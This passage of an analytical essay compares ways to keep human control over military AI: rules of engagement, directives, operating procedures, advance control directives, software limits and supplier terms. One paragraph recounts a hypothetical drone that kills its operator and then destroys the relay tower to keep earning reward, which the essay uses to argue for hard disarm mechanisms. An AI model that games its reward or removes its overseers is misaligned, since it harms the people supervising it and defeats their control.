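Pauses suit planned attacks much better than missile defence. Hawley warns that operators who supervise too closely during a mass missile attack can prevent the system from working. The F/A-18 case also shows that a pause needs a clear ending, so the order to prepare the weapon should be different from the order that allows it to fire.

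A rule or an accompanying directive can require each of these remedies, but the force has to provide the means to carry them out. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Remedy | What the rule could say | What the force must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Only operators who have passed an exercise with false tracks in the past 60 days may use automatic mode. | Instructors, simulators and enough time in the job |
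| Interface design | The operator must record an identification before viewing the software's. | A display that can hide the software's answer |
| Guaranteed warning | Use automatic mode only if the weapon alerts the operator at least 17 seconds before firing. | A weapon that can give that warning |
| Workload limit | One operator may review no more than 80 proposals an hour. The rest must wait. | More operators, or acceptance of fewer attacks |
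| Enforced pause | Making a launcher ready does not authorise fire. The watch officer must give a separate order. | Controls that keep the two steps apart |
| Records | The reviewer must log the evidence for each approval and the time spent on it. | Somebody who reads the log and acts on it |

The requirement for separate orders would not have saved the F/A-18 without a change to the Patriot's settings, because the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, regardless of the officer's intent. Minimum review times have a similar weakness, because an operator can satisfy a 60-second minimum by just waiting. A commander should therefore also check how often reviewers reject proposals, since 500 approvals in a row mean either that the software is extremely good or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

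### Teamwork instead of supervision

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo argue in *Human control of AI systems* (2024) that control is better understood as the product of collaboration between people and machines than as something a human supervisor exercises alone. On this view, designers should plan how people and machines exchange information and divide the work throughout the task. Puscas finds that recent research on interface design has shifted similarly, towards "human–AI teaming".

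The argument that teamwork would keep operators aware is persuasive. People who take part in a task know more about its current state than people who wait for an alarm, and Hawley attributes much of Patriot's problems to turning operators from active controllers into monitors. Teamwork would also let the machine flag possible mistakes by the operator, which might have helped aboard the Vincennes.

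It is less convincing about responsibility. Bode says people do not fully control the space in which they and AI make decisions together, so it may be hard to say afterwards who chose a target. Calling the software a teammate could also strengthen the moral buffer, since people are used to sharing blame with colleagues. Collaboration is also impossible when operators have only two seconds' warning of a missile.

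A drafter can adopt the useful part without giving the software any of the authority. At the port, the operator could identify each boat first, and the software could then raise an alert if its classification differed. The operator would have to look again before attacking, and under rule 150 D the operator would still select the target.

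## Rules of engagement, other directives and machine settings compared

A coalition that wants an operator to select every boat the port's munition attacks could put this requirement in its rules of engagement (ROE), in doctrine, in a standing procedure or in a directive that a commander signs before launch. Engineers could also build a munition that cannot choose targets, or a supplier could forbid customers to let its software choose them. The wording might be much the same each time, but the method used affects who can change the requirement, who knows about it, and what happens if somebody ignores it.

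### Why rules of engagement suit the task

In the essay for the Lieber Institute, Vestner argues that regulation of military AI must be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible, and that ROE meet all these needs.

Vestner uses "holistic" to mean that the rules should reflect more than legal and military considerations. ROE already combine legal limits, political aims and military needs, so a government could add an ethical limit, such as a ban on software selecting people, without creating a new kind of document. Vestner would also let ROE set acceptable levels of predictability and error.

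The rules must be specific because a highly autonomous weapon needs different limits from software that manages health care. Even one program may need different limits for different jobs. Image-recognition software might both count trucks for supply planners and propose trucks as targets, and only the targeting job requires a person to check every result. A commander can adopt ROE for one mission and one use, and change them as events develop.

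In a 2021 chapter, Vestner compares ROE with the instruments above and below them. Doctrine applies across all the services, so it is the right place to settle whether a force regards AI as a tool or an agent, and which functions it will never delegate. But doctrine is too general to set rules for a single port. Orders are the most specific instrument, but Vestner expects formal orders to become irrelevant for controlling AI, because programmed parameters and the operator's inputs will serve the same purpose. That is true only of the machine, because the operator is still a soldier, whom a watch officer can order to switch to automatic mode.

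Another advantage, according to the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, is that a short instruction may help operators and commanders more than a long technical document, since many of them lack the background to understand an AI system's weaknesses. The people who issue the rule can do the difficult thinking. They might forbid using a system in certain conditions because nobody has tested it there, because pressure would probably lead to automation bias, or because the public would object to relying on it. An operator can obey the rule without knowing which reason applies, but is then less likely to notice a similar danger that the rule doesn't cover.

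These arguments show that ROE could set levels of autonomy and human control over military AI, but not that they would do so better than the alternatives. Vestner's essay cites no operation in which ROE set the form of human control over an AI system. The closest precedent is the Brimstone missile, whose autonomous mode was incompatible with the ROE for Afghanistan.

### What happened when experts tried to draft such rules

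On 6 and 7 November 2024, the Asser Institute held a workshop to find out whether ROE could control military AI in practice. Bérénice Boutin, Jonathan Kwik and Marten Zwanenburg convened it for two research projects, DILEMA and ELSA Lab Defence. The Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a plan for fifteen military, technical and research experts from different countries to draft ROE together for a hypothetical case. The organisers were curious about the result because military commanders usually write ROE without such a mixed group.

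The participants attended seminars before working through the case. They tested numbered ROE and considered how the authorities who issue directives could turn technical matters into clear guidelines. The organisers had also planned to ask which risks ROE could not reduce.

The experts agreed that ROE remain fundamental to military operations, but thought that AI's complexity and unpredictability may also require separate directives for particular contexts. The Asser Institute's policy brief on the workshop advises drafters on how to approach, analyse and formalise these directives. It also calls for continuing training for operators, whichever instrument is used.

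This conclusion is closer to Vestner's position than it may appear, since Vestner would let ROE refer to manuals and directives for the details. The two positions differ on how much ROE can specify, which depends on how much an operator needs to be told. A numbered rule has room for "Select each boat on live video", but not for a list of the sea states, light levels and camera angles at which the recognition software failed its tests.

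The workshop is good evidence that people who know both the law and the technology find numbered rules too restrictive. It is weaker evidence about crews, because a drafting exercise cannot show whether a tired operator would follow a longer directive better than a short rule.

### Rules for people and rules for weapons

Traditional ROE set out when people may use force, assuming that a person will judge each use. With a loitering munition that picks its own targets, the operator's last decision may be to launch it. In that case, a rule that only limits when the operator may fire doesn't cover what the munition attacks over the next half hour.

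This gap supports a shift to weapon-specific ROE. Boddens Hosang foresees such a shift, but only as "some customization" of a classic system that is otherwise adequate. The chapter also distinguishes oversight from control. A person watching an automatic air-defence gun can shut it down to prevent more firing, but cannot stop a round already fired. A weapon-specific rule would have to address in advance much of what the operator cannot correct afterwards.

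Marcin Marcinko, a Polish scholar of the law of war, asks in the extended abstracts of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) whether fully autonomous weapons would need different ROE from those of the people they fight alongside. Marcinko observes that ROE sound categorical but often leave soldiers to use their experience and intuition to decide how to react to a particular threat. A sailor applying Sanremo rule 20 D, on forcible interference with the mission, can usually tell an attack from an accidental collision. Engineers would have to specify the difference for a machine, and Marcinko leaves open whether they could.

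When rules are weapon-specific, a force needs new ones whenever it buys a new weapon. Rules can also be too broad. In a note on cyber operations, Boddens Hosang remarks that regulating "computers or software in general" would be even more meaningless than the narrower rules under discussion. A rule about "AI systems" would have the same fault, since it would cover both the gun on the breakwater and a program that forecasts fuel use. The port's draft rules avoid both problems fairly well by naming the weapon, the function and the person responsible.

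Some automatic systems need no such rule. Boddens Hosang excludes those that release only smoke, flares or chaff (strips that confuse radar), because they do not normally use force in the sense relevant to ROE.

### Operating procedures and records

Standard operating procedures set out how crews should run their equipment. In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research recommend extending them to AI. Several armies already have detailed drone procedures for operator handovers, lost signals and emergency landings. A version for AI could list the checks before a mission, the people who may activate the system, and the steps for taking manual control if it malfunctions or the target is ambiguous. Related documents on tactics and techniques could describe how an analyst should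 interpret an alert from recognition software, check the target, and pass a doubtful case to a superior.

Procedures work best for things that stay the same from one mission to the next. The port's crews should hand the munition over to the next shift in the same way during deterrence and open war, and they will do it more reliably if they have practised it often. But the people who write a procedure for a type of drone don't know which neighbouring country its operators will face, or how anxious their government will be about provoking that country.

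For that reason, Persi Paoli and Afina leave decisions about authority to ROE. A rule could let software flag targets while requiring a person to confirm each attack. (They call this "human-on-the-loop", although a person who must confirm each attack is in the loop.) Another rule could let a senior commander authorise a system to act without human involvement when a swarm of drones attacks a ship. They also suggest that ROE could confirm that commanders and operators are responsible for the results. They consider this a clarification, because the chain of command already assigns authority at each level.

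Persi Paoli and Afina's recommendations on records fill a gap in ROE. Pilots and cyber operators already keep logs. Persi Paoli and Afina want AI systems to produce audit trails, and they want operations rooms to log every instruction about using those systems. After a mission, the force would review how the system performed. Suppose the munition sinks a fishing boat at the port. Rule 150 D required the operator to select the target on live video, but investigators need a log to find out whether the operator did. They also need the raw video, because a log compiled by software will not include a boat the software failed to detect.

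### Deciding before the machine acts

Some machines act too quickly or too slowly for useful human supervision. Software defending a network may respond before its operator has read the alert, while an underwater vehicle may cross an ocean so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders take responsibility for these systems beforehand by signing an "advance control directive". The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide.

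The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would run the system through simulated missions at a speed humans can follow, slowing down the network defence and speeding up the ocean crossing. The commander would then decide what the system may do in each situation. Devitt lists nine things the document should contain:

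- a description of the system, including its vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is meant for
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal framework
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for which functions, from the manufacturer to the subordinates on the spot
- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged system
- the records it must keep for later review

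The commander who signs must know the system in detail, while more senior officers need a summary of its main decision points. When a system regains contact, it sends its record to the commander, and the planners can use what they learn in the next directive.

Devitt expects such directives to connect with ROE and does not present them as a replacement. At the port, ROE would determine whether the munition may search the Sea Box, and the directive would record why the commander chose a five-second limit on lost contact and which jamming scenarios the team had tried. The directive would also place responsibility on somebody who had time to think. After an accident like the F/A-18 shootdown, attention would go to whoever approved the system's settings months earlier as well as to the officer who gave the last order. But Devitt adds that commanders cannot bear moral responsibility for a decision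 if others gave them only part of the relevant information.

The medical comparison also counts against the idea. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, despite some success, for example with dementia patients. Decisions near the end of life are complicated, and a patient's condition can change quickly. Devitt replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that its acceptance of the agreement will not change.

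Restricting the system does help, but its constancy has drawbacks as well as benefits. Care directives fail partly because circumstances change, and a machine that follows its instructions exactly will follow them in circumstances nobody foresaw. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Advance directives are therefore most promising for narrow tasks in fairly simple surroundings. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

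### Limits in the software

Like Vestner, HCSS (2021), the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, recommended programming core ROE into robotic and autonomous systems.

A programmed limit acts at machine speed but, like an alert, can only cover what the system can measure. It can be a boundary on a map, a time limit, a maximum number of strikes or a list of radar signatures. A person still has to judge "hostile intent" and "excessive harm to civilians" because the system cannot measure them.

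The way engineers program a limit matters as much as its content. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a thought experiment about a drone that earned points in simulated training for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission to attack, the drone killed the operator. After the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders. Brendan Walker-Munro and Sam Hartridge discuss the story in the Asser Institute's conference materials and warn that a quick fix for one such problem may leave the underlying tendency in place. The case is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how often real systems behave this way. But it illustrates why a prohibition should not be implemented as a penalty that software can trade against other goals. A separate mechanism that disarms the warhead outside the permitted area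 would be much safer.

Somebody also has to translate the written rule into settings, and it is easy to make a mistake. If a technician enters the four-kilometre belt around the Sea Box as four nautical miles, the belt becomes 7.4 kilometres wide, and the munition will stop its search because of boats that pose no problem. Making the belt too narrow would be more dangerous. A second person should compare the settings with the rule before launch.

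Vestner reports a suggestion that AI could choose which ROE to apply, and thinks AI could help staff manage ROE. Vestner also warns that people may struggle to oversee the rules if there are more of them and they change more quickly. A force that let targeting software choose its own rules would lose much of the benefit of having them.

### The instruments compared

The table describes typical practice, which varies between countries. Advance control directives are still a proposal, so their row shows how they would probably work.

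| Instrument | Issuer | Addressee | Detail | Speed of change | Publicity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Defence ministry or armed service | The whole force | General principles | Slow | Often public | Training and supervision |
| ROE | Government or senior command | Commanders, and through them operators | Who may use which kind of force, and when | Quick, by message | Mostly secret | Military discipline, where ROE are orders |
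| Targeting or tactical directive | Operational commander | Units on a type of mission or with a type of weapon | Conditions for attacking a target or using a weapon | Quick | Mostly secret | Military discipline |
| Standard operating procedure | Armed service or unit | Crews | Step by step | Moderate, because crews must retrain | Varies | Training, inspections and logs |
| Advance control directive | The commander who signs it | The system and those responsible for it | Planned responses for one deployment | Slow, because planners must test changes | Probably secret | Programming, records and later review |
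| Machine setting | Engineers or the operator | The machine | Exact values | From seconds to months | Mostly secret | Automatic, if the system works |
| Supplier's terms | A company | The customer | Broad types of use | Slow, unless the supplier withdraws | Varies | Refusal of service or legal action |

No single instrument does everything well, so a sensible force would divide the requirement among several. A useful test is whether a change would alter who decides to use force, or in which circumstances. If so, it belongs in the ROE. If it would only affect how a crew carries out that decision, a directive or procedure is better.

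At the port, the requirement for an operator to select each boat belongs in the ROE. A tactical directive could define adequate video, a procedure could cover shift changes, and the munition's settings could enforce the boundary of the Sea Box. By this test, draft rule 150 F is too detailed. The ROE should require the munition to stop searching when it loses contact, but a directive could set the five-second limit, so the commander could adjust it after tests without requesting new ROE.

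### Tactical detail and large-scale war

This division largely answers the objection that ROE are not meant for tactical instruction. A rule about who selects the target is no more tactical than existing rules on retained decisions or means of identification, whereas a rule about camera angles would intrude on the commander's tactical judgement. The objection is still a good reason to keep the rules short.

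Chris De Cock, a retired colonel and formerly the senior military legal adviser at the EU's military-strategic headquarters, objects more fundamentally that forces have carried restrictive peacetime ROE into war (*Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Lieber Institute, 2024). Peacetime rules allow only the minimum force needed to counter a threat, whereas in armed conflict forces may attack the enemy on the basis of status. Soldiers given both kinds of rule may not know when they can open fire. De Cock thinks a large war needs only one rule, authorising attacks on declared hostile forces, including civilians who take a direct part in hostilities.

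De Cock mainly criticizes the confusion of two legal standards, which a rule about human control need not cause. For example, the rule "The operator must select each boat on live video" does not require the boat to be threatening anyone. The coalition could still lose a battle under this rule if there were too many boats for the operators to select, so the practical worry remains even if the legal one is resolved. Rules with conditions, such as the port's permission for autonomous attacks in the Sea Box during hostilities, are one way to address this. They let the force relax control where doing so is least dangerous, while keeping the requirement elsewhere.

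De Cock also accepts that governments may want policy limits in war, but would put them in the operation plan, under "constraints and restraints", or in its targeting annex. A requirement for human control could go there too. It would lose the numbered format and the familiar system of requests and authorisations, but it would still bind the commander. For a large war this may be the better choice, provided the limits reach the operators.

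### Secret rules that somebody can loosen

Governments keep most ROE secret for good reasons, as the port gun's threshold for automatic mode illustrates. But people cannot hold a government to rules they have never seen. The flexibility that Vestner praises makes this problem worse, because a government could replace "the operator must select each target" with a much weaker rule in one classified message.

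Governments sometimes announce that they want looser rules. In a speech to senior officers at Quantico in September 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" and promised American troops fewer restrictions. Outsiders can't learn from such speeches which rules have changed, or whether any of them concern autonomous weapons. Looser rules aren't necessarily worse, because some restrictions lead to soldiers' deaths without protecting anyone.

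A government could reduce the problem by publishing the minimum requirements for human control and keeping the details secret. A statute or published policy might require a person to select every human target, while the classified ROE specified how. The provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the defence bill in June 2026 is an attempt to set such a public minimum. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that states with secret doctrine on AI could publish a short unclassified summary, and the same could work for ROE. A government could also be required to tell a parliamentary committee, in private, whenever it relaxes a rule on human control.

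These measures depend on a government willing to adopt them and a legislature that provides oversight. Even with them, outsiders still could not verify what crews do. The objection therefore holds against ROE as a promise to the public or to other states, but not against ROE as a way for a government to control its own forces.

### When a supplier sets the limits

A company can also limit what armed forces do with its software, and in 2026 such limits led to a lawsuit. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, using a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

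Anthropic told the court that the designation was retaliation for its refusal to provide technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). The government argued that the military and its contractors could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time over its "ideological" views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was also trying to find a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. That is in tension with the claim that the company is a danger, though a government can want a product and still distrust its supplier.

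The courts have disagreed, partly because there were two designations. The Pentagon made each under a different statute, which led to separate cases (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

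Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider its September ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The September ruling was still in force when Morse wrote.

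The courts are deciding whether the government applied the label lawfully, not whether companies should limit how armies use AI. The argument for such limits is that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses, may publish its terms, and can hold to them even if a government secretly loosens its ROE. The argument against them is that voters did not choose the company, and it cannot see the classified situation a commander faces. Its terms are also likely to be too broad. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" could be read to cover a gun that shoots down missiles, which even the ICRC would permit under certain conditions. The limit also lasts only until the force finds a supplier with fewer objections.

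The government's worry about reliability also matters to drafters, who should read the supplier's contract before writing a rule. Suppose the port's munition ran on software whose licence forbade autonomous attacks. Commander Port Defence might activate rule 150 C during a raid and find that the supplier had disabled the function.
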